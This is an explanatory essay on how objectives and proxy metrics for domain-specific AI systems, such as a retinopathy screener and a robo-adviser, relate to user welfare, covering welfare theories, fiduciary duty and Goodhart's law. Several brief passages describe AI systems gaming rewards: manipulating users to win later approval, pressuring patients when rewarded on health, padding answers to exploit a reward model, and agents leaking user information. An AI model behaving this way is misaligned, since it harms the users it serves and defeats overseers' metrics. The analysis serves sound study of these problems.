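# Setting the objectives of domain-specific AI systems: user welfare and proxy metrics

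## What an AI system's objective is and where it is set

A domain-specific AI system is software for work in one field, such as reading retinal photographs, managing savings or tutoring schoolchildren in algebra. Developers build one by choosing something they can measure and adjusting the software until that quantity rises or falls as they want. The people the system serves usually care about something else, such as still being able to read at seventy or not running out of money in retirement. Developers can't specify these outcomes directly, so they measure something related, and how well the system serves people depends a good deal on how closely that measure tracks those outcomes.

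### The basic terms

An *objective* is whatever people train, tune, select or pay a system to increase or reduce. The *target* is the outcome the system should serve, such as a patient's health, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in its place. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for medical data in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. They describe the target as what researchers claim to predict, such as disease or need, and warn against treating it as interchangeable with the variable that happens to be in the database.

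How a proxy gets into the software depends on the training method. In supervised learning, developers show a model many examples, each with a recorded answer called a *label*. A spam filter, for example, learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A formula called a *loss function* scores the model's errors. If the model gives a message a 0.7 chance of being spam and the label is 1 (spam), one common formula gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. *Reinforcement learning* does not use labels. The system tries actions, a *reward function* scores them, and training makes the system more likely to choose actions that raise its total score.

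*User welfare* is how well things go for the person the system serves, over the period its advice affects. For a film recommendation that is an evening; for a pension plan it may be forty years. Philosophers and economists disagree about what welfare consists of, but Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, give a common way of writing it down for a whole population:

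welfare = average over all people x of w(x) × u(x)

Here u(x) is how much person x gains under the system's decisions, and w(x) is the weight someone has chosen to give that person. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that accuracy is a special case of this formula, in which everybody gains 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one, and all the weights are equal. A mistake about a sprained ankle then counts as much as a mistake about a stroke. A developer who maximises accuracy has therefore already decided whose welfare counts and for how much, probably without noticing.

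European law separates a system's objectives from its purpose. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) give the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents with few errors, while its intended purpose is to help a department do its work. The guidelines add that some objectives are explicit, because a developer encoded them, while others are implicit and can only be inferred from the system's behavior.

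### Five points at which people set an objective

People set an AI system's objective in five places, one of which is the formula in the code. They choose the label or reward, the weight on each kind of error, the rule that turns a prediction into an action, the metric the product team uses to judge releases, and the contract that determines who gets paid for what. Two products show how much the goals set by these choices can differ.

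IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician reading the image. Wealthfront is an American company that invests its clients' savings automatically. Lawyers could argue about whether its portfolio software is AI, because the Commission's guidelines exclude some systems used for well-established methods of mathematical optimisation. But the company publishes the software's objective, which makes it unusually easy to inspect.

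The label is one of the places where an AI system's objective is set. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, contains separate detectors for the lesions typical of the disease, and its developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the system's authorisation. The trial compared the system's output with grades from a specialist reading centre, where three experts examined photographs and the majority decided. A patient counted as positive at level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or with swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). The trial did not follow patients to see who lost their sight.

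Wealthfront writes its objective out as a formula. According to Wealthfront's *How do you determine the portfolio that offers the maximum expected return*, the software looks for the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, where risk means variance, the average squared distance of returns from their mean. In symbols, it chooses the portfolio p that

maximises μ(p), subject to σ²(p) ≤ v

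where μ is expected return, σ² is variance and v is a ceiling that reflects the client's tolerance for risk. Since November 2024, Wealthfront has also tailored portfolios to the client's tax level, with the aim of raising expected returns after tax.

A screening tool can miss disease or raise a false alarm, and someone has to weigh these errors against each other. The tool's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. The designers of the IDx-DR trial, with input from the FDA, set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The tool caught 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it, so it missed 25 patients and referred 65 needlessly. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety. They worry less about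 false alarms because an eye specialist sees everyone the tool refers, so nobody gets needless treatment.

One can put a judgement like that into numbers. Let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm, and q the model's estimate of the chance of disease. Referral is better when q × M exceeds (1 − q) × F, or equivalently when q is greater than F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore refer every patient whose chance of disease is above 10%. The makers of IDx-DR locked its threshold before the trial began, which also fixed an implied weighting of missed disease against wasted appointments.

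For an investment adviser, the corresponding errors are taking too much risk and taking too little. Variance is a crude measure of these errors because it penalises a surprisingly good year as heavily as a surprisingly bad one, and Wealthfront concedes that its framework has limits in handling very unlikely, very large losses. The company keeps its questions to a minimum. According to Wealthfront's *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?*, they cover the client's willingness to take risk and ability to bear it, and the company estimates ability from projected retirement income and spending. Advisers have never agreed on how to weigh willingness against ability. CFA Institute's *Net Worth Optimization* (2025) proposes a solution to this question, which had puzzled its author for decades.

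A prediction has no effect until someone attaches an action to it. IDx-DR gives one of two instructions, quoted by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018): refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months. When a photograph is too poor to read, clinics should retest or refer at once, according to the FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. This rule matters because 10 of the 33 trial patients whose images the software could not read had the disease. Sending such patients home would harm them but leave the tool's published sensitivity unchanged, since the calculation excludes them. Wealthfront's software acts on its own output by rebalancing portfolios, reinvesting dividends and selling losing holdings to cut the client's tax bill (Wealthfront, 2024).

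The product team also needs a measure of whether a new release is better than the old one, and this measure may differ from the formula in the code. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* uses Facebook as an example. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from finding relevant content to fostering "meaningful social interactions". Engineers then made a separate change to the function that ranks posts.

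Under the FDA's decision on IDx-DR, the company must file again if a change to the system shifts its rate of false positives or false negatives far enough. Researchers can also choose a different measure. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a later trial of autonomous AI that measured whether young people with diabetes completed their screening, and the completion rate rose to 100%. The headline figures that Wealthfront gives its shareholders are revenue, assets on the platform, net deposits and the number of funded clients. None of these is a client's return after tax, which the portfolio software is meant to raise, though Wealthfront's engineers may well use other measures from day to day.

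Contracts can also give a firm incentives that differ from its system's objective. Wealthfront charges 0.25% on most of the assets it invests, but in its 2025 financial year advisory fees brought in only 24% of revenue and cash accounts 75%, according to Quartr's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Registration Filing summary*. TradeInformer's *Wealthfront posts record $96.6 billion in platform assets as revenue rises 7%* reports that in the quarter to April 2026 invested assets were 39% higher than a year before, while cash was only 3% higher and revenue only 7% higher. The firm earns a higher fee on each dollar held in cash than on each dollar invested, and the portfolio formula doesn't include this difference. This is evidence that the firm has an incentive to favour cash, not that it gives bad advice. The same spring, Wealthfront offered a better interest rate on cash to clients who set up a monthly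 direct deposit and also funded an investment account, which encourages them to invest.

With a diagnostic tool, for example, a vendor that charges by the scan would gain from more scans, an eye clinic that bills by the visit would gain from false alarms, and an insurer would gain, at least in the short term, from fewer referrals.

### Why developers use a proxy at all

Developers often cannot train a system on the target itself because the outcome comes too late. Retinopathy can take years to cause loss of sight, and by then the software being tested would be obsolete. Measurement also costs money, and even the substitute measure was expensive in the IDx-DR trial, where every patient needed a certified photographer and expert readers. Some targets are disputed, as the argument over investors' risk shows. Others are never recorded. Hospitals keep detailed records of what care cost but not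 of what care a patient needed, so a much-criticised health-care algorithm used cost as a proxy for need.

Doctors have good evidence that early detection of retinopathy saves sight, so a grade on a severity scale is a reasonable proxy to predict. Problems tend to arise when people optimise for a proxy. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is an objective in the sense defined above.) *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people have optimised a metric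 to the point where further optimisation does no good or does harm.

In the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* that organisations reward what they can easily see and then wonder why they do not get what they hoped for. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) apply this idea to prediction and argue that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. The problem Kerr described does not require the pressure that Goodhart had in mind, because a reward can be for the wrong thing from the start.

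### Wrong target, poor proxy, bad learning

When a system fails the people it serves, the complaints are similar whatever the cause, but different causes need different fixes.

An AI system can have the wrong objective even if its developer measures that objective perfectly. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that trains a model to choose which students get extra help before a graduation exam. The model picks the students for whom the help will probably work, but ignores how much each student would gain from passing, and would do so even if it predicted without error. Adebamowo and colleagues similarly object that ordinary validity tests check whether a variable captures a concept, but not whether it was the right concept. IDx-DR is a milder example. It checks only for retinopathy, so in the trial it did not flag 6 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Its developers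 chose this scope because the evidence that early detection helps is strong for retinopathy and, they argue, lacking for glaucoma.

The same trial happens to contain a measurement of a poor proxy for the right target. Doctors now prefer to diagnose oedema at the centre of the retina with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina's thickness. The scans found 19 patients with this condition. Expert readers who had only the photographs found 6 of those 19. Finding the oedema was a sensible aim, and photographs were a weak way of recording it. (The software, as it happens, flagged 16 of the 19.)

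The objective may also be sound but the model may have learned it badly, so that it performs poorly on new cases. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, compared with 87.2% in the clinics after statistical adjustment. Part of this drop comes from a stricter test. Abràmoff and colleagues note that experts in the laboratory graded the same images that the software analyzed, while those in the trial graded images covering more than twice as much of the retina. Some of the drop may also come from poorer photographs, since clinic staff had four hours of training.

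In one well-known case, a proxy problem looked like bad learning. A model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death, which was true in the records because doctors had treated asthmatics more aggressively. Weuts and colleagues class this as a failure of specification, which seems right. A doctor deciding whom to treat aggressively needs to know how likely a patient is to die without that treatment. The records showed deaths among patients who had received it, so more data of the same kind would only have made the model more confident in this association.

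### The user and everyone else

"User" can mean different people. In the FDA's description of IDx-DR, the "users" are the clinic staff who upload photographs. For questions of welfare, the user is the patient, who may never touch the software, and the clinic is the *operator*, the party that runs it. The *payer* may be another party, such as an insurer or an employer. *Third parties* are people affected without taking part. They include drivers stuck in traffic that a ride-sharing service has made worse, and patients waiting for an eye appointment behind 65 people who did not need one. A Wealthfront client is both user and payer, which removes one possible conflict but does not change the firm's interest in cash.

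Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective function. Users seldom have this power. For example, Facebook surveyed thousands of people about which content they found meaningful and trained its ranking model on their answers, but Partnership on AI notes that the company did not consult them on whether meaningfulness was the right thing to measure.

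### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims that an objective helps or harms users rest on kinds of evidence that vary greatly in strength. Argument can establish that a target omits something important, but not how often this hurts anyone. Mathematical proofs can show when optimising a proxy must make the user worse off, given certain assumptions, but they don't establish whether a real product meets those assumptions. Audits and official records show what systems in use did, usually after the event and only where someone could get the data.

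Computational experiments can isolate the effect of the objective by changing only the loss or reward function and holding the data fixed, but they use only patient data and don't follow real patients. Experiments with language models similarly test the effect of using approval as the reward, often with simulated users who have nothing at stake. Elicitation studies record what users and professionals say they value and want. Platform experiments measure how large numbers of people behave when a company changes what its system promotes, but behaviour is itself a proxy for welfare. Trials and field studies that follow patients, students or investors to an outcome come closest to measuring welfare, but they are slow and expensive for the same reasons that lead developers to use proxies.

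## Arguments about what counts as user welfare in medicine, finance and other advice

Before developers can judge whether software makes its users better off, they have to decide what counts as being better off. Rosenfeld and Xu's formula for welfare leaves this open, because u(x) can stand for pleasure, money or eyesight. Philosophers have disagreed about the question since Plato, and some of their disagreements would change what a screening tool or an investment program does.

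### Three accounts of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think people are better off when they get what they want, which economists describe as satisfying their preferences. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

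Suppose a woman with diabetes dreads hospitals, and an AI tool screens her for eye disease. On a desire theory, the tool should weigh errors as she does. If she thinks a missed disease is only three times as bad as a needless hospital visit, the tool should refer her only when her chance of disease is above 25%. A hedonist would count her fear before the appointment and her misery if she later lost her sight. On an objective list theory, sight and independence would probably be good for her, and perhaps knowledge of her condition would be too, in which case an accurate result would benefit her even if no treatment could help.

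Her financial adviser faces the same choice. A desire theorist would tell the adviser to buy the shares, at least if she understands the risk. A hedonist would try to improve how she feels about her money, which might mean showing her the balance less often. An objective list theorist would first make sure she could pay for housing and medical care for the rest of her life.

The three accounts usually agree. Going blind is unpleasant, almost everyone wants to avoid it, and any list of goods would include sight. A doctor can therefore practise for a lifetime without a theory of welfare. People who build software that optimises a single number have less room to be vague, because someone has to choose that number.

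Economists came to favour preferences over pleasure partly because they could observe people's choices and put prices on them, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare. Developers who learn from clicks and purchases have the same practical reason to favour preferences, but the fact that preferences are easier to measure is not evidence that they are what matters.

Hedonism has a well-known difficulty with deception. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, and he thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Bernard Madoff's fraud raises a similar problem in finance. He sent his clients statements showing steady gains that he had made up. On a strict hedonist view, a client who died content in 2007, the year before the fraud collapsed, lost nothing by it. Hedonists can reply that people who care about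 reality tend to end up with more pleasure, and that this explains the intuition against plugging in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly because of Nozick's machine. Still, few people would want a financial adviser who judged their welfare only by how content they felt.

Critics call objective-list theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it.

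### Informed and retrospective preferences

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted seems to make a person better off. This is an objection to counting every satisfied desire as welfare, and it also applies to products that make people want to open them again every morning.

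Many desire theorists therefore count only *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. The woman with diabetes might feel differently about hospitals if she knew what untreated retinopathy does, and differently about her shares if she knew how often individual companies fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that would estimate what people would want with better information or more thought. It describes this as a partial solution, since preferences also change for reasons other than learning facts.

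If a client would want an index fund once informed but doesn't want one now, giving her the fund satisfies none of her actual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that counts this as a benefit has become an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to identify what belongs on the list. An adviser who overrides a client in the name of her informed preferences is therefore relying on a view about what is good for her. The adviser can avoid this difficulty by giving her the information and then asking again.

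*Retrospective preferences* are what people say afterwards that they are glad to have had or done. Their advantage is that the user by then knows how things went. But a client who put all her money into one company and made a profit will endorse that decision, even though it was a bad one when she made it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adjust to what is available, so a patient who has got used to poor sight may report little regret. Patients who have died can't be asked. And a system rewarded for later approval can raise its score by changing the user instead of serving her.

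Fixing preferences at an earlier date can hold people to values that they would otherwise have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies this value lock-in as one of the main risks, using simulations and mathematical models of a population in which personal assistants follow their users' past preferences.

### Aligning a system with its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences vary with context, change over time and depend on other people. When a person's preferences conflict, the preferences alone don't determine which ones a system should serve. But people do have standards for what makes a good tutor or a good assistant. The paper proposes aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its role,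 as negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. When companies train a language model on human ratings, they typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters are then judging the answer against a standard, and may not personally want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people know how to weigh cost against quality. They say a general assistant should ideally admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, respect the user's values and avoid harming others.

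Roles seem to change what counts as good behaviour. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) gives the example of a teacher who can explain evolutionary theory honestly without believing it, because her personal beliefs play no part in the lesson. It also argues that the norms of honesty for AI systems are underspecified because their social role is underspecified. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) lists roles that chatbots already fill, including tutor, mental health provider and romantic partner, which call for different norms.

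A domain-specific system has a narrower role, but that role may still be ambiguous. A retinopathy tool could serve as a screener that refers anything suspicious, or as a gatekeeper that protects scarce appointments. These roles call for different thresholds for referring the same image.

One objection to this proposal is that the norms of a role may serve the people who perform it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) cautions that social norms can encode exclusion, domination or harm, and asks designers to separate describing a norm from endorsing it. For example, *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which financial advisers' own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. Advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year,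 roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which adjust their risk as the client ages. If both earned 6% a year before costs, the advised portfolio would be about 35% smaller after thirty years. A system trained to imitate these advisers would learn their habits as well as their skills.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that such advisers break their own professed norm of fitting the portfolio to the client. They also acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and they want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This deals with the worst cases in principle, but professional bodies and companies send representatives to negotiations, while patients and small savers mostly don't. Without a negotiation, the paper allows systems to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but the developer will often have to work out what those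 norms are.

### Fiduciary duty as a ready-made specification

Fiduciary law already provides one set of role norms that protects the weaker party. It requires a *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, trustee or investment adviser, to act with loyalty and care towards the person who depends on them. Loyalty means putting that person's interests ahead of the fiduciary's own, and care means doing the work competently and diligently.

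Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two justifications for fiduciary duties. Clients are vulnerable to experts whose work they can't check, and no contract can list everything an expert should do. AI developers face the second problem too, since they can't write down everything a system should do. The law deals with this problem by setting an open standard and letting courts review particular decisions afterwards.

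The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees investment advisers. Its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides their duty of care into three parts: giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best execution of trades, and monitoring over the course of the relationship. The duty applies to automated advisers as well as human ones, and the SEC has brought a case against Charles Schwab over its robo-adviser.

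What counts as care can even come to depend on mathematical theory. In 1830, a Massachusetts court expected trustees to prefer regular income to speculation. Many American states have since adopted a "prudent investor rule" based on modern portfolio theory, which also underlies Wealthfront's portfolio formula.

Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into six steps for designers and auditors. They establish the context in which the system works, identify whom it serves, assess those people's interests, decide how to combine differing interests, check that the system is loyal to them, and check that it meets the field's standard of care. At the second step, a medical system might serve the patient's best interests while simply obeying the staff who operate it. Benthall and Shekman also describe two legal models of loyalty, an obedience model in which a fiduciary follows instructions and a best-interests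 model that gives the fiduciary more discretion. An e-mail provider follows the best-interests model when it briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident.

Several authors want to extend these duties to AI. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and make it prioritise users' interests. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) places the duty on the developer and applies it to assistants that people rely on over a long period, including tutors and advisers. He adds duties of good faith and candour, so a developer would have to tell users about changes to a system and give honest reasons for them.

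Lange's most useful distinction for choosing an objective is between three kinds of metric. Loyalty requires the developer to optimise a signal that tracks benefit to the user. User satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for that benefit, so relying on it is at first a problem of competence, which falls under care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the proxy fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

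On this view, a conflicted decision breaches the duty even if nobody suffers. A trustee who puts the trust's money into her own business has done wrong even if the business thrives. Lange says that developers must eliminate such conflicts or neutralise them, for instance by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that trains the model. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. American rules for investment advisers are more lenient, because an adviser may keep a conflict, such as an incentive like Wealthfront's to favour cash, if it discloses the conflict fully and fairly.

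Critics doubt that the duties would work at this scale. Lange reports that Khan and Pozen (2019) objected to a broader plan to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries", citing conflicts built into the platforms' business, the difficulty of enforcement, and the risk that a fiduciary label would crowd out stronger regulation. Lange limits his proposal to assistants that cultivate reliance and offers it as a complement to regulation, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Another objection is that directors also owe duties to shareholders. Benthall and Shekman answer that directors already have to obey the law while pursuing profit, so a legal duty to users would be one more limit of the same kind.

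Another objection is that software is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that conversational systems, unlike ordinary tools, act as advisers, and that the duty can in any case fall on the companies that build and deploy them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies a more specific difficulty, which is that the company deploying a chatbot usually adds hidden instructions that can conflict with what the user asked for.

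*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents can fail to act in users' interests even if they have no self-interest. Rules against self-dealing won't catch all such failures, so the duty of care matters more. Instructing an agent to be loyal isn't enough either. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tests a prompt that tells a language model to work out the user's real objective and protect information that others could use against her. Three models given this prompt still scored between 21 and 33 for leakage, where lower is better.

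Fiduciary law defines whose interests count much more clearly than what those interests are. A user's "best interest" could mean satisfied preferences, good experiences, or a set list of goods such as health, so a developer loyal to its users still has to choose how to measure their welfare.

### Outcomes for a diagnostic tool

A diagnosis helps a patient only through what happens afterwards, so measures of accuracy can't show whether a diagnostic tool does any good. Survival time after diagnosis can also mislead, because finding a disease earlier lengthens it even if the patient dies at the same age. Suppose a cancer causes symptoms at 67 and kills at 70 whatever doctors do. If software finds it at 63, the patient lives seven years after diagnosis instead of three and counts as a five-year survivor, but all he has gained is knowing about the cancer four years earlier. A fairer test compares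 deaths among everyone offered the tool with deaths in a similar group not offered it.

Survival also doesn't measure the harm from conditions that disable without killing. For these, researchers can measure *function*, meaning what the patient can still do, such as read, walk or drive. Function would be the natural outcome to measure for a retinopathy tool.

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) combines length of life with health. Each year of life is multiplied by a weight, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs, while eight years at 0.9 equal 7.2. A tool that maximised QALYs would choose the shorter life, but a patient who hoped to see a grandchild graduate in nine years might reasonably object. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being* describes QALYs as a rough measure of health often used as an indicator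 of welfare.

*Patient-reported outcomes* are patients' own answers to questions about their symptoms and daily lives. They measure experience more closely than a scan does, and can pick up pain or fatigue that no scan shows. But they have the same weakness as retrospective preferences, because people adapt to illness.

These measures correspond loosely to the three accounts of welfare. Survival and function belong on most objective lists, QALY weights usually come from people's stated choices between health states, and patients' reports come closest to recording their experience. When all of these measures improve together, a developer does not need to choose between the accounts.

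Accuracy and welfare diverge most sharply in *overdiagnosis*, the detection of disease that would never have caused trouble. Suppose a more sensitive tool finds ten extra cancers. Three would eventually have killed the patient, and early treatment saves one of these patients, who gains 10 QALYs. The other seven would never have caused symptoms, but nobody can tell which ones they are, so all ten patients have surgery. If each of the seven patients treated unnecessarily loses 0.05 QALYs a year to after-effects for twenty years, they lose 7 QALYs in total, and the tool does slightly more good than harm. If each loses 0.1 a year, they lose 14, and the tool does more harm than good even though its sensitivity is the same. This calculation leaves out the harm to the two patients whom surgery didn't save.

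Asking patients afterwards would not reveal the problem, because someone who had surgery for a harmless cancer and is still alive years later will probably believe that the software saved her life.

### Outcomes for a financial adviser

A wealth manager might describe its aim as "long-term client stability", which is vague. One way to measure it is to estimate the chance that a client can meet her spending needs every year. This measure is easy to explain, but it treats a small shortfall and a large one as equally bad.

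Suppose a client needs 40,000 a year. Plan A has a 95% chance of giving her that amount and a 5% chance of giving her only 10,000. Plan B has a 90% chance of giving her 40,000 and a 10% chance of giving her 36,000. Plan A has the higher success rate, but its average shortfall is 1,500 (5% of 30,000), compared with 400 (10% of 4,000) for Plan B. Most people would prefer Plan B, so an adviser needs to measure how large shortfalls are as well as how often they occur.

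Economists often handle both with *expected utility*. They convert each possible level of spending into a score, called its utility, and average the scores using their probabilities. A common formula is

u(c) = c^(1−g) / (1−g)

where c is spending and g measures how much the client dislikes risk. (When g is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c.) With any positive g, an extra 1,000 is worth more to someone living on 30,000 than to the same person living on 80,000.

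Take a client with g = 3 who faces an even chance of 30,000 or 80,000 a year. Her utility function is then −1/(2c²), so the certain income c that she would value equally satisfies

1/c² = ½ × (1/30,000² + 1/80,000²)

which gives c of about 39,700. She should prefer a sure 50,000 to the gamble, although the gamble averages 55,000. An adviser who maximised her average income would choose the gamble and leave her worse off by her own standards.

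The gamble's value depends heavily on g. It is worth its full average of 55,000 to someone with g = 0, about 49,000 with g = 1 and about 35,500 with g = 5. Companies usually estimate attitudes to risk with questionnaires, so a few inaccurate answers can reverse the advice. The formula also assumes *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that only proportions matter. With g = 3, a gamble between 300,000 and 800,000 is worth about 397,000. This may be wrong for a client whose rent is a fixed sum, because the formula doesn't include a threshold below which she can't pay it.

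"Stability" can also mean steadiness over time. If the adviser adds up utility across years, a client with g = 3 who alternates between 30,000 and 80,000 is about as well off as one who gets a steady 39,700. The order of good and bad years doesn't affect the sum, although some philosophers think a life that improves is better than a declining one with the same total. Many models also discount the future. At 3% a year, utility thirty years away counts for about 41% of utility today, which is a large reduction for a pension. Benthall and Shekman's audit procedure sensibly includes asking designers whether they discount future rewards, and by how much.

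An adviser could combine these measures by maximising expected utility while keeping the chance that the client cannot cover essential spending below a limit. Someone would still have to decide which spending is essential, and the client seems the best person to ask.

### Paternalism, trade-offs and other people

A theory of what is good for someone doesn't entitle anybody to impose it. A patient is still entitled to refuse an eye examination, and a client to lose her own money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold a demanding view of welfare and still oppose every kind of paternalistic interference. Erickson suggests a middle course, in which a fiduciary chatbot could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, but refuse egregious requests. He admits that the line is hard to draw, and suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, and whether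 it affects only the user.

The objection is stronger when a developer uses welfare as a training reward. If the reward depends on patients' health, every refusal lowers the score, and training favours whatever gets patients to agree, including pressure. Adding autonomy to the list of goods helps only if it has enough weight.

Some people think no weight would be right. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that a weighted sum lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. If a chatbot loses ten points for revealing private data, training will favour revealing it whenever doing so makes the answer helpful enough to gain eleven. They argue that privacy, safety and truthfulness should act as constraints in the contexts where they apply. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, take a similar approach to goods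 including physical, emotional, financial and relational well-being, with safeguards to stop gains in one from hiding serious losses in another. They say their measure isn't ready to be used as a reward function, since nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in the field.

Constraints work well for acts like deception, which a system can refrain from. They work less well for risks, because almost any action carries some chance of harm. A screening tool that was required never to miss a case would have to refer everybody. The IDx-DR trial's minimum sensitivity was a constraint, but setting it meant judging how many missed cases are tolerable.

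The user's interests can also conflict with other people's. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone affected. A system can achieve direct alignment without social alignment. For example, a prescribing tool that always recommended the strongest antibiotic might serve each patient well but speed up the spread of resistant bacteria.

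Fiduciary law deals with only part of this. A trustee with several beneficiaries has a duty of impartiality, which allows unequal treatment as long as it doesn't stem from favouritism or self-interest. The trustee doesn't owe this duty to outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant promote its user's interests within limits that protect others, and Korinek and Balwit look to norms, laws and markets to supply those limits. This division seems sensible for most advice. A retinopathy tool can tell a patient honestly that she should see a specialist, while the health service decides how many specialists to employ and who should see them first.

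## Mathematical results on when optimising a proxy harms the user

Developers who have decided what counts as user welfare will usually still have to train the system on a proxy for it. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proved that optimising a proxy eventually leaves the user worse off under some conditions and does no harm under others.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal G that nobody can observe directly and a metric M that people use instead. They describe four ways that selecting for high M can fail to produce high G. Their examples involve wind speeds and school tests, but there are many others in medicine and finance.

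*Regressional* failure happens because every imperfect metric contains noise. In the simplest case, M = G + noise, so choosing the highest M means choosing partly for luck. Suppose fund managers' skill at beating the market has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year around an average of zero, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a manager's skill is last year's excess return times 1² / (1² + 3²), or a tenth. An automated adviser that chooses a fund because it beat the market by 10 points should expect it to beat the market by about 1 point next year. The client can expect less than the headline figure but still more than the average return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because one can discount the score using Bayes' rule, as in this example.

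*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Lowering a diabetic patient's blood sugar protects her eyes over the range doctors usually see, but lowering it far enough makes her faint and can kill her. A developer may have fitted a straight line to a curve, and the line may work well for ordinary patients. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge stops reading properly in a storm too strong for its design.

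*Causal* failure happens when a metric is correlated with the goal but raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. A patient's temperature usually falls as an infection clears, so it is a fair guide to recovery. But paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the infection, so a system rewarded for normal temperatures would learn to recommend paracetamol to patients who needed antibiotics. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a good predictor of the outcome but makes the outcome worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learns to predict human ratings may reward length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

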